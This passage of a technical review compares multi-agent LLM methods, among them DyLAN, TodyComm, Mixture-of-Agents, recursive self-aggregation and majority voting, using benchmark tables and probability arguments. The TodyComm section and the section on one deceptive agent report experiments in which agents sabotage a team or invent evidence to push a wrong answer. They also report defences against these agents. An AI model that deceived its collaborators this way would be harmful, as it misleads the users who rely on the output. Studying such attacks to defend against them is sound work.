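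Some of the selections look odd. The doctor received the highest score of the seven candidates in high-school computer science, and the team for college mathematics included a lawyer. That team still raised accuracy from 40% to 65%, DyLAN's most striking result. Every score reported for this subject is a multiple of 5%, which fits a sample of 20 questions, so the gain is probably five questions. On the five subjects for which Liu and colleagues give details, selection raised accuracy from 63.5% to 73.6%, while four agents chosen at random reached 64.8%. Across all of MMLU, cutting seven agents to a selected four raised accuracy only from 69.5% to 70.5%.

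### What DyLAN gained

Liu and colleagues ran their main tests on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. MATH has 5,000 competition problems, and HumanEval has 164 Python functions to complete. The figures in brackets are the average number of calls to the model per question.

| Test | Single answer | Debate | DyLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 66.4 (1) | 69.3 (12) | 70.5 (4.39) |
| MATH (%) | 31.6 (1) | 32.4 (8) | 35.7 (7.15) |
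| HumanEval (%) | 73.2 (1) | not run | 82.9 (16.85) |

DyLAN was more accurate than debate and used fewer calls. The call counts leave out the trial run that selects the team, although a designer can reuse that team for later questions. They also give all calls equal weight, even though an agent that reads four responses processes far more text than one that reads only the question.

DyLAN saved calls on MMLU by stopping early. Four initial answers and a full exchange among four agents take eight calls, so an average of 4.39 means that most runs ended before the agents had completed an exchange. On those questions, DyLAN worked much like a vote with a two-thirds threshold. The main MMLU and MATH tables don't include a plain majority vote, so we can't tell from them how much the ranking and exchange added to voting. Liu and colleagues included repeated sampling in their online-shop test, where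 DyLAN scored 68.3 with 24.85 calls, compared with 58.0 and 25.75 calls for three samples per step. Other researchers later compared DyLAN's personas with voting.

MATH is a clearer test of filtering during a run, because all four agents had the same prompt and had not been chosen through a trial run. DyLAN's 3.3-point lead over debate there is large relative to the sampling error on 5,000 problems. On MMLU the lead was 1.2 points, and Liu and colleagues used a fifth of the test set, roughly 2,800 questions, which gives a score near 70% a standard error of about 0.9 points.

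They then switched off one mechanism at a time:

| Version | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Full DyLAN | 70.5% (4.39 calls) | 35.7% (7.15 calls) |
| Without early stopping | 70.1% (13.00 calls) | 35.0% (13.00 calls) |
| Without dropping agents | 69.9% (7.05 calls) | 33.8% (8.20 calls) |

Early stopping mainly saves calls. Dropping agents accounts for 1.9 points on MATH, more than half of the lead over debate, but only 0.6 points on MMLU. Removing the ranker raised the average number of calls per MMLU question by 2.66, from 4.39, which is hard to explain. Keeping all four agents to the end adds at most three calls to a question, and only if the run gets past the second step. With an average of 4.39 calls, few runs can have got that far.

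On HumanEval, Liu and colleagues varied the numbers of agents that write code and agents that review it:

| Team | Calls per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 writers, 6 reviewers | 23.04 | 76.2% |
| 4 writers, 4 reviewers | 16.85 | 82.9% |
| 4 writers, 3 reviewers | 14.64 | 81.1% |
| 4 writers, 2 reviewers | 12.50 | 77.4% |
| 3 writers, 3 reviewers | 11.73 | 78.0% |
| 3 writers, 2 reviewers | 9.60 | 75.6% |

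The full team of twelve solved fewer problems than the selected team of eight, which supports the view that weak members do harm. Liu and colleagues also infer that reviewers matter slightly more than writers. Removing a reviewer from a team of four writers and three reviewers lowers the score by 3.7 points, while removing a writer lowers it by 3.1, a difference of one problem.

Part of the gain on HumanEval probably comes from running code. The selected team included the syntax checker and a unit tester that also runs code. When GPT-4 chose a team from the role descriptions alone, it left out both, and that team solved 78.0% of the problems. DyLAN's advantage over a single answer also shrank with a better model. With GPT-4, a single answer solved 88.4% and DyLAN 92.1%. Reflexion, in which a single agent revises its own work, reached 91.4% with fewer than half as many calls.

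### Learning who should read whom

DyLAN removes an agent from the whole conversation. TodyComm, by Fan and colleagues, can keep an agent in the team but change which agents read its messages from round to round. A small neural network, separate from the language models, gives each agent a number between 0 and 1. The network's inputs describe what the agent and its neighbours have written so far and how much they differed. The value of a link between two agents is the product of their numbers, so for agents with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the possible links have values of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.24.

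The program first sets aside agents with low numbers. It then adds links in descending order of value, skipping any that would create a loop or exceed a limit on how many peers an agent may read from or write to. After the last round, the same network weights each agent's answer. Fan and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding choices that lead to a correct final answer. Unlike DyLAN's importance score, this training requires questions with known answers.

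The TodyComm experiments used six GPT-4.1-nano agents over four rounds, counting the initial answers as the first. In the third or fourth round, two, three or four agents began to argue for a particular wrong answer. With two such agents, TodyComm scored 72.1% on MMLU, compared with 64.9% for a fully connected team and 69.3% for AgentPrune, an earlier method that learns which links to remove. With four, TodyComm scored 64.7%, the fully connected team 41.4% and AgentPrune 53.4%.

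These are large gains, but the comparison favours TodyComm. The rival methods let all six agents contribute to the final decision, so four saboteurs can outvote two honest agents regardless of which messages the agents read. TodyComm can exclude saboteurs from the decision as well as control who reads whom, and the results do not separate the effects of the two. On MMLU, the team with two saboteurs scored only slightly higher than an undisturbed single agent, which scored 70.6%. With four saboteurs, limiting each agent to one incoming and one outgoing link raised TodyComm's score from 64.7% to 70.6%, the same as the single agent's.

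When only two agents turned against the team, TodyComm did worse than competing methods on the medical questions of MedQA, scoring 61.0% against 67.0% for the best of them. Fan and colleagues left cooperative settings, in which every agent is honest, to future work. Their results show that filtering protects a team from sabotage, which is a different problem from the ordinary mistakes that DyLAN's ranker is meant to catch.

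### Keeping the messages that disagree

DyLAN keeps the responses that look best. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, argue for keeping those that disagree, because an agent learns little from a third copy of an answer it has already read. They treat each response as a noisy estimate with variance σ² and assume that any two responses have correlation ρ. The average of N responses then has variance

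σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N,

which equals the variance of an average over N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent responses. If ρ is 0.5, four agents are worth 1.6 independent ones and eight are worth about 1.8. No number of agents is worth more than two.

The formula shows why extra copies add little, but it does not support discarding them, because a larger N always lowers the variance unless the responses are perfectly correlated. The case for removing copies is that agents may follow an answer simply because they have read it several times, an effect the formula does not include.

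In this method, an extra language model call takes all the responses and the current majority answer, and outputs the numbers of the responses that differ most from one another and from the majority. The program then passes those responses on unchanged. If two agents answer A and one answers B, the agents that chose A may read only the argument for B, while the agent that chose B reads all three responses. Each prompt also includes the last majority answer and an uncertainty score for every response.

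Nguyen and colleagues tested teams of four on six sets of questions, including arithmetic, formal logic and medicine. The table shows average accuracy (%):

| Model | Single agent | Majority vote | Plain debate | Keeping disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 58.3 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 63.1 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

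This study compares filtered debate with a majority vote, which DyLAN's main tables don't include, and filtered debate does better with all four models. But the vote used only the four initial answers, while debate used those plus eight more from its two rounds, as well as the filter's calls. Nguyen and colleagues also report the better of the two rounds for each debate method, which gives debate an advantage over a single vote. All four models are small, and the lead over voting was largest for the smallest one.

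It is also unclear whether the filter works because it keeps disagreeing answers. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, plain debate scored 46.3%. Keeping disagreeing answers raised this to 79.7%, but keeping the most certain answers gave 75.3%, and keeping similar answers, the opposite rule, gave 73.0%. The result for disagreement varied by 6 points between runs. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the filter kept an average of 3.7 of the four messages in arithmetic, so it can hardly have changed what the agents read. Much of the gain may come from the added vote and uncertainty scores, or from using any filter.

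Filtering can also hurt performance. In the same tests, a method that keeps only the more confident half of the responses lowered Llama3.1-8B's average to 61.4%, well below that of plain debate and even below that of a single agent.

### Silencing the lowest-ranked agent

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) tested how such rules affect a conversation by comparing four protocols with the same prompts, models and settings. Three agents, each running on a different open model with 3 to 21 billion parameters, estimated the effect of 20 world events on US inflation. Each protocol had two rounds, including the initial one, and Zargari Marandi repeated every event five times.

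In the within-round protocol, agents speak in turn and read what others have just said in that round. In the cross-round protocol, they read only messages from the previous round. The third protocol adds a judge to the cross-round version, who scores the agents after the first round, silences the lowest-ranked one, and tends to let the better ones speak earlier. In the fourth protocol, agents never read one another's messages.

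| Protocol | Turns that respond to a named peer | Difference in vocabulary | Fall in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-round | 0.320 | 0.663 | 0.434 |
| Cross-round | 0.282 | 0.640 | 0.359 |
| Cross-round, one silenced | 0.256 | 0.639 | 0.647 |
| No interaction | none possible | 0.717 | 0.325 |

The last column is 1 minus the ratio of the final to the initial variance of the agents' forecasts, limited to values between 0 and 1. Silencing an agent brought the forecasts together much more than any other protocol, and the difference was statistically significant. Some of this convergence may not come from persuasion, since removing an outlying forecast narrows the spread even if no agent changes its forecast.

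Ordinary exchange between rounds did not produce significantly more agreement than no exchange. Agents that never read another agent's output also moved closer together in their second answers, so convergence alone is not evidence of communication. Zargari Marandi did not measure whether the forecasts were right, so the experiment shows that silencing an agent speeds up agreement, but not whether the group agrees on a better forecast.

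### Filters on stronger models

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, compared many filters on one team, which consisted of Grok 4.1 without extended reasoning, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral Small 3.2. Their own method trains a small network to decide, for each agent, which responses to put in its prompt. It considers them one at a time, and each decision takes into account those already admitted. The training reward is highest when a message turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the penalty is equally large for the reverse. Each test had 100 questions, and the table shows average accuracy (%):

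| Method | MATH-Hard | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full debate | 65.7 | 67.5 | 63.7 |
| Random filter | 64.5 | 65.3 | 64.2 |
| S²-MAD, a rule-based filter | 60.0 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| Trained filter | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| Vote over repeated answers from all three models | 64.0 | 62.7 | 66.2 |

The rule-based filter did worse than passing everything on or filtering at random. Only training improved scores consistently, by 1 to 3 points, and it cut the cost of full debate by less than 3%. Ye and colleagues' method beat voting on all three tests, which they say settles whether debate is worthwhile. On MMLU-Pro, however, it led by less than 0.2 points, scores varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, and voting cost about a fifth less.

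In *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro*, Kwak, Jo and colleagues (2026) used a filter with much stronger models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved college physics problems independently, and the process stopped if two of them agreed. Otherwise, a separate call to Gemini checked each solution and removed any that it did not judge fully correct. The three models then tried again with only the remaining solutions, if any, in their prompts.

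On 200 text-only problems, a single model was right 72.0% of the time. The three models together reached 79.5%, which rose to 80.5% when Kwak and colleagues replaced an expensive tie-breaking model with a check for whether two answers have the same physical value. They attribute the gain to selecting reliably among answers the models had already produced. The extra rounds, in which the models read the filtered solutions, did not increase the total number of correct answers.

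## The case for combining answers layer by layer

Some researchers have a model read several responses and combine them into a better one, without any debate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, based this approach on an effect they call collaborativeness: a language model tends to write better responses when it can read those of other models, even weaker ones. All six models they tested showed the effect.

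### How Mixture-of-Agents works

Mixture-of-Agents arranges models in layers, as DyLAN does, and each layer after the first receives only the user's request and the previous layer's responses. For layer i,

yᵢ = ⊕ⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ) + x₁, and xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ.

Here x₁ is the user's request, xᵢ is the input text to layer i, Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ) is model j's response, and the plus sign joins texts end to end. The symbol ⊕ means that a program inserts the responses into a synthesis prompt.

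The synthesis prompt includes instructions to combine the responses into one high-quality response and a warning that some of the information in them may be biased or wrong. The result should be accurate and comprehensive, and should do more than copy the responses. The model has to evaluate the responses critically, but it sends no criticism to its peers and gets no replies from them.

A proposer supplies candidate responses, and an aggregator combines them into a new one. Models in the middle layers do both. A model that is good at one role is not necessarily good at the other. With WizardLM as the proposer, a two-layer system scored 63.8% on the benchmark described below, but with WizardLM as the aggregator it scored 52.9%.

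The last layer needs only one aggregator, whose response is the final output. In the default version, six open models each write a response in both of the first two layers, and one of them, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, then writes the final response, for a total of 13 calls. The method doesn't rely on counting matching answers, so it also works for requests such as advice or essays.

### What the AlpacaEval scores show

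Wang and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a GPT-4 evaluator estimates the probability that the tested system's response is better than one from a 2023 version of GPT-4. The win rate is the average of these estimates, statistically adjusted because such evaluators favour long responses. The 13-call system scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, the previous top model. On their own, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat scored 43.9% and WizardLM, the best of the six models, scored 51.3%.

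A benchmark of this kind can show which system's responses the evaluator prefers, and Wang and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.98 with human preferences. It can't establish that a response is correct, because the evaluator has no answer key. The scores also depend heavily on the length correction. Without it, WizardLM alone scored 62.3%, higher than the 13-call system's 59.8%. A fine-tuned model with nine billion parameters later reached 76.7%, far above GPT-4o, which reflects the evaluator's preferences more than general ability. Prompting for comprehensive, well-structured replies may suit those preferences too.

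### Six models, or one model six times

To test whether the aggregator merely picks the best proposal, Wang and colleagues had the same model choose one of the six responses instead of writing a new one. Synthesis scored clearly higher than selection. The synthesised text also overlapped most with the proposals that the evaluator rated highest, so the aggregator seems to draw on good responses and add something to them, at least by the evaluator's ratings.

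Wang and colleagues then compared six different proposers with six samples from a single model, using two layers. The different models scored 61.3% and the single model 56.7%, and the team concluded that variety among models helps.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. Their method, Self-MoA, sampled WizardLM six times and kept Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the aggregator. It scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the six-model team. They suspected that Wang and colleagues, who did not name their single model, had chosen a weaker one. The 2024 figures support this. When Wang and colleagues tested each model as a proposer, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat scored exactly 56.7%, and WizardLM's 63.8% already beat the mixed team.

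Li and colleagues also used tests with definite answers: MMLU, the MATH competition problems, and CRUX, which asks for the input or output of short Python functions. They had a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model, and tried 13 mixtures of them. The general model, Qwen2-7B, was the aggregator throughout this table:

| Test | Best single model (%) | Best mixed team (%) | Best model sampled six times (%) |
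|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| CRUX | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
| MATH | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

On CRUX and MATH, no mixture matched the best model working alone. On MATH, even repeated sampling lost accuracy when the general model wrote the synthesis. When the mathematics model synthesised its own samples, it scored 69.8%, barely more than with a single answer. Self-MoA also had an advantage because Li and colleagues chose the best model for each test in advance. When they pooled the three tests and Self-MoA had to use the coding model for all of them, the best mixture scored slightly higher, 60.0% to 59.7%.

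They then fitted a regression to about 70 teams per test:

t = αq + βd + γ.

In this equation, t is the system's accuracy, q is the average accuracy of its proposers, and d is the effective number of different responses they give. Both q and d are measured in standard deviations so that α and β are comparable. An increase of one standard deviation in quality was associated with 2.6 more points on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH. The same increase in diversity was associated with 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 more points. Quality helps more than diversity, but the size of the gap depends partly on which teams were in the sample. Two of the three models scored about 16 points lower than the mathematics model on MATH, so quality varied widely between teams. Among equally good models, quality would explain much less.

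Both papers can be right because adding a different model increases variety but also changes the average quality. Wang and colleagues' six models ranged from about 25% to 53% on AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues first combined 30 samples from Qwen2-7B on MMLU. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which is equally accurate, then raised the score by about 2 points, while adding the coding model, which is about 5 points worse, lowered it by more than 1.5. Mixing equally accurate models does not always help, however. Six samples from Llama scored 71.3%, while three each from Llama and Qwen scored 70.7%.

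Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, put the same trade-off into a formula. Let M be the average quality of a mixed team's responses, O the average quality of its best response, and s the share of the gap between them that the final step captures. The output then has quality sO + (1 − s)M. Mixing beats a single stronger model of quality μ only if

s > (μ − M)/(O − M).

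If M is 60, O is 80 and μ is 68 (invented numbers), the final step has to capture more than 0.4 of the gap between M and O. The formula assumes that repeated samples from one model are about equally good, but Self-MoA's gains make this doubtful. Maryanskyy and colleagues also found, on 42 tasks, that having judges pick one response beat synthesis every time, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. But win rates shrank by 53–67% when judges who had not helped pick the responses did the scoring.

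Later results on mixing models remain inconsistent. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that eight agents on mixed models beat eight on the best single model by up to 14.28 points in formal logic, although those agents voted or debated instead of synthesising answers. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that mixing model families did not produce the expected variety of behaviour in hiring, peer review and programming.

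The aggregator can also discard whatever variety the proposers produce. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) describes a run on an Erdős problem in which one model proposed a structured function and another proposed a constant. The constant scored better, and the aggregator adopted it with a mathematical justification, so nothing of the structured idea remained to build on.

### Criticism inside a layer

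*Attention-MoA* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds criticism between agents to each layer, which Mixture-of-Agents leaves out. Five models respond separately. Each then compares its response with the other four and writes advice to each of the other models and to itself, making 25 pieces of advice in total. The models revise their responses, and a summary agent merges them. From the second layer on, another agent reads the outputs of all layers so far, writes the layer's output and decides whether to stop. A good point from an early layer can therefore still reach the final answer.

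With five large models from 2025, this method scored 91.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 88.6% for plain Mixture-of-Agents and 73.5% for the best single model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Synthesis without any exchange of advice thus accounts for about 15 of the 18 points gained over the best single model. Criticism added 2.6 points with the large models and 2.3 with five smaller ones, but it required 25 pieces of advice and five revisions in every layer.

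### Recursive Self-Aggregation

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, combine Self-MoA's single model with many more rounds. Their method, RSA, works as follows:

1. One model writes N solutions independently. These are the first population.
2. A program draws N random sets of K different solutions from the population.
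3. For each set, the model reads the question and the K solutions and writes an improved one. The N new solutions replace the old population.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, then picks one solution at random from the last population.

With K = 1, the model revises each solution on its own, which is self-refinement. Venkatraman and colleagues usually use N = 16 solutions and sets of K = 4, with ten aggregation steps after the initial answers. Each prompt then contains at most four solutions, but after two steps a solution can draw on all 16 originals. The chance that none of the 16 sets includes a given solution is (1 − 4/16)¹⁶, or about 1%. If only one solution is correct, it will therefore almost always appear in at least one set, but every set that includes it will also include three wrong solutions.

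They tested RSA on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and SuperGPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The table shows accuracy (%):

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Self-refinement, ten steps | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
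| Majority vote | 68.3 | 35.0 | not run | 48.2 |
| One aggregation | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| RSA, ten aggregations | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

Voting is a strong baseline because it used as many responses as RSA. RSA still processed more text, since each aggregation call also takes four solutions as input. Each competition has only 30 problems, so RSA's lead over voting, averaged over four runs, is between one and two problems on AIME and nearly four on HMMT. RSA needed repeated aggregation to beat voting on AIME, where a single aggregation scored well below the vote. On SuperGPQA, voting scored higher than RSA.

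RSA also raised the score of a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, from 37.8% to 59.3% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which test abstract reasoning. That was better than Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about a tenth of the cost.

Venkatraman and colleagues tracked how often a population contained at least one correct solution. This share stayed roughly the same from step to step in mathematics and fell by 6–8% in programming, while the accuracy of a randomly chosen solution rose towards it. RSA may produce some new correct solutions, but it loses at least about as many, so its net effect is to spread those the model had already found.

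### Combining solutions or solving again

If an aggregator reads four wrong solutions and answers correctly, it may have combined their sound parts, or it may simply have solved the problem again. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, separated these possibilities by giving the same model the problem without any solutions. The model was again Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on AIME and HMMT problems, with a single aggregation. The table shows accuracy (%):

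| Correct solutions among the four | Aggregation | Fresh attempt | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When all four solutions were wrong, reading them lowered accuracy. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered it, by 16.4 points compared with a fresh attempt, so misleading answers can't be the whole explanation. The model wrote an average of 1,737 tokens when it had wrong solutions to read, instead of 8,310, which suggests that it skipped some of the work. When two or more solutions were right, aggregation was more accurate than a fresh attempt, but so was a vote, which needs no further model call.

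Synthesis could matter most in the middle row, since a vote rarely finds a lone correct answer. Aggregation did far better there on average than a fresh attempt, but the difference was not significant in Farmanfarmaian's test. The harm in the top row was narrowly significant, but that result depended on only about 20 problems. Farmanfarmaian also showed that the model can combine solutions in principle. On an artificial task in which two wrong solutions each supplied half of the answer, the model succeeded 76.7% of the time with those solutions and never without them.

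Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, tested whether aggregators follow the reasoning or count the answers. They took sets of eight attempts in which four to seven were right, left the reasoning unchanged, and swapped the final answers so that the majority answer became wrong. This should hardly affect an aggregator that follows the reasoning, but accuracy fell by up to 52 points for a prompted model and up to 64 for one trained to aggregate with reinforcement learning, both small Qwen3 models. Much of what looks like synthesis in such models may therefore be voting that uses more compute than counting the answers would.

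### When more rounds or more solutions stop helping

Repeated aggregation can settle on an answer too early. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) use the term "attractor" for a set of answers that further rounds rarely leave. They ran RSA with three open models on olympiad mathematics and game puzzles, and 61% to 89% of runs entered an attractor within four populations, counting the initial one. This is harmless if the answer is right, but when two runs on the same question both settled, in 5–13% of pairs one run was stuck with only wrong answers while the other's attractor included a right one.

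Rance and colleagues then had the program choose one of the three models at random for every call. With this mixture, 67.7% of olympiad runs settled early, compared with 88.7% for GPT-OSS-120B alone. The mixture found correct answers to more problems at some point in the run, but it also abandoned correct answers more often, and GPT-OSS-120B alone was more accurate at the end. The dispute over mixing models therefore extends to whether a system keeps the correct answers it finds. Only a schedule that balanced exploration against keeping good answers beat GPT-OSS-120B alone, by 2.2 points on the olympiad problems.

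Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, found that RSA's accuracy could also fall as the population grew, even though a larger population is more likely to contain a correct solution. They had the model repeatedly score solutions in random groups and used the scores to guide aggregation, which improved coding results by 11 points. Repeated scoring made the rankings more consistent, but some wrong solutions consistently outscored right ones. They estimate that these consistent misjudgements would make up 91–99% of the ranking error that remains no matter how much computing power goes into scoring.

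RSA also applies the same effort to every question, easy or hard. In *ODSA* (2026), a separate model reads the stored solutions and chooses the next action after each step.

### Training models to aggregate

Ordinary training rewards a model for solving a problem, not for improving on four existing solutions. Venkatraman and colleagues found that this mismatch can hurt performance. After standard reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B did worse with RSA than the original model on four of five tests. When they added training prompts that contained four candidate solutions, the trained model beat the original on four of the five tests, including programming, although the training set contained no programming problems.

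Newer methods train the proposers as well. In *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026), the same model first makes several attempts and then writes combined answers from different subsets of them. Only the combined answers earn a reward, and each attempt receives credit according to how well the subsets containing it did. A wrong attempt with a useful idea can therefore still count as a success. On mathematics, this scored up to 15% higher than a standard method that trains single answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) rewards the attempts when at least one is correct, which encourages variety, and rewards the aggregator when its single answer is correct.

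Wu and colleagues avoid the long prompt by briefly training a small set of additional weights on the eight attempts for each question. The adjusted model then answers from the question alone. Its accuracy fell by only 5 to 17 points in the test with swapped answers, so it relies far less on counting. When all eight attempts were wrong, it did much better than other aggregators. But it still averaged 4.5 to 4.9 points less than the same models reasoning at length with no attempts to learn from, which agrees with Farmanfarmaian's finding that starting fresh works better than starting from four wrong solutions.

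### One deceptive agent

In Mixture-of-Agents, the last aggregator writes the output and no vote can overrule it. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested the effect of one dishonest agent on a system with two layers of three models and a final aggregator. They told the agent to argue against the responses it read and allowed it to invent evidence. With Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator, the system's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, which eliminated the benefit of using several models.

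The damage was far greater on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The final aggregator, Mixtral-8x22B, could not see the passage. The honest agents knew the right answer and wrote arguments for it without stating it. In the worst case, each agent had only part of the passage, and a single deceptive agent in the second layer cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Mixtral scored 37.9% without any help. This set-up is extreme because the aggregator had almost nothing to check the arguments against, but a system that divides documents among agents would put its aggregator in a similar position.

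Larger aggregators resisted deception better, although a Llama model with 405 billion parameters did only slightly better than one with 70 billion. Three deceivers did less harm in the second layer than in the first, because reading honest responses made their own arguments less misleading. When Wolf and colleagues forced them to ignore those responses, they did more harm in the second layer. Several defences that don't require known correct answers, partly inspired by the way Venice elected its doge, recovered most of the lost performance.

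## The case that voting accounts for most of the gain

Many of the experiments described so far compare communicating agents with a single answer, and several don't include a majority vote as a baseline. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of debate's gain comes from voting alone. They concluded that most of it does, and that communication often adds nothing.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

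In the main experiment, five copies of one model debated for two, three or five rounds, not counting the initial answers. The group's answer was always decided by majority vote, so the experiment compares a vote before the debate with a vote after it.

Two of the seven benchmarks test mathematics, with 100 arithmetic expressions and 300 GSM8K word problems. Two come from MMLU: professional medicine (272 questions) and formal logic (126). The other three have 300 questions each. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and HH-RLHF asks which of two texts is more helpful or less harmful. The table shows average accuracy (%) over all seven for fully connected teams:

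| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.05 | 62.03 |
| Vote over initial answers | 76.91 | 72.42 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.77 | 69.29 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.12 | 67.88 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.50 | 67.61 |

The vote did best with both models, although it used five responses per question and the shortest debate used fifteen. Longer debates did worse, and after five rounds Qwen's average was below that of a single answer. Sparsely connected teams did about as well as fully connected ones, but teams with a central agent did much worse, at 65.5% for Qwen and 60.9% for Llama after two rounds.

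For Qwen, however, voting's lead over two rounds of debate comes entirely from mathematics. Voting solved 99% of the arithmetic problems and debate solved 76%, and that difference alone is enough to produce the three-point gap in the averages. On the five tests outside mathematics, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. For Llama, voting still scored higher on those five tests, 66.1% to 64.7%.

Debate also scored higher than voting on some individual tests. After two rounds of debate, Qwen scored 85.7% on CommonsenseQA, against 83.0% with a vote, and 80.5% on professional medicine, against 79.4%. On formal logic it scored 55.6% against 54.0%, but Choi and colleagues list the same debate set-up at 52.4% elsewhere in the paper, which is below the vote. Llama's clearest gain from debate was on HH-RLHF, where it scored 52.3% against 49.7% and guessing would score 50%. Each of these gains amounts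 to eight questions or fewer. Outside mathematics, then, two rounds of debate and a vote are hard to tell apart on this evidence, and the vote takes less compute.

### How a vote magnifies a small lead

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five agents independently has a 60% chance of choosing the right one. A majority vote is right if at least three agents are. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, the chance of exactly four is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and the chance of all five is 0.6⁵ = 0.078. These add up to 0.683, so the vote is right about 68% of the time. With 25 such agents, it would be right about 85% of the time.

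If there are more than two options, the right answer can win without being the choice of most agents, as long as it is the most likely one. For N agents and K options, Choi and colleagues prove that

P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), provided N > K/Δ².

Here Δ is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. The bound approaches 1 as the team grows, however small the gap, but it is of little use for small teams. With four options and a gap of 0.1, it applies only to teams of more than 400 agents.

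Voting magnifies errors in the same way. If each of the five agents has a 40% chance of being right, their vote is right 32% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions the model tends to get right and hurts on those it tends to get wrong.

### Belief as a set of counts

To explain why debate added so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one has a belief of 3/5 = 0.6 in the right answer, and gives that answer 60% of the time. When the agent reads a response, it adds 1 to the count for the answer it contains and ignores everything else in the response.

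Suppose this agent reads five answers, including its own, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. If four are right, its belief rises to (3 + 4)/(5 + 5) = 0.7, and if only two are right, it falls to 0.5. On average, three are right, so its expected new belief is (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6.

Such a process is called a martingale, meaning that the expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals the current one. An example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may rise or fall a lot but has an expected change of zero.

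The general proof follows the same steps. Let an agent have a total count S and a belief p in the right answer, so that its count for that answer is pS. It reads n answers that are right with average probability q. Its expected new belief is

(pS + nq)/(S + n),

which equals p if q = p. The theorem therefore needs a symmetry condition: the agents whose answers it reads, itself included, must on average believe in the right answer as strongly as it does. Identical agents in a fully connected team meet this condition, because they start with the same counts and then all add the same answers. An agent that reads only its own earlier answers meets it too, so in this model self-refinement doesn't help either. In a ring, agents read different sets of answers, their beliefs drift apart, and the condition can fail.

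### What agreement does to a later vote

The theorem is about the average agent, but the accuracy of a vote also depends on how independent the agents' errors are, and communication makes them less independent. In the example, all five agents add the same five answers to their counts. If most of those answers are wrong, every agent shifts toward wrong answers, and the agents can no longer correct one another's chance errors by voting.

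In this example, a second vote is right 66.7% of the time, averaged over all possible initial answers, compared with 68.3% for the first. If the agents went on to agree completely, the vote would be right only 60% of the time, the same as one agent. Debate can therefore lower the accuracy of a vote even when the average agent stays as accurate as before.

On questions that most agents get wrong, agreement makes the vote more accurate instead of less. With a starting belief of 0.4, the vote's accuracy rises slightly after one exchange, from 31.7% to 33.3%. In both cases, agreement moves the vote's accuracy towards that of a single agent.

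### Does the average agent stand still?

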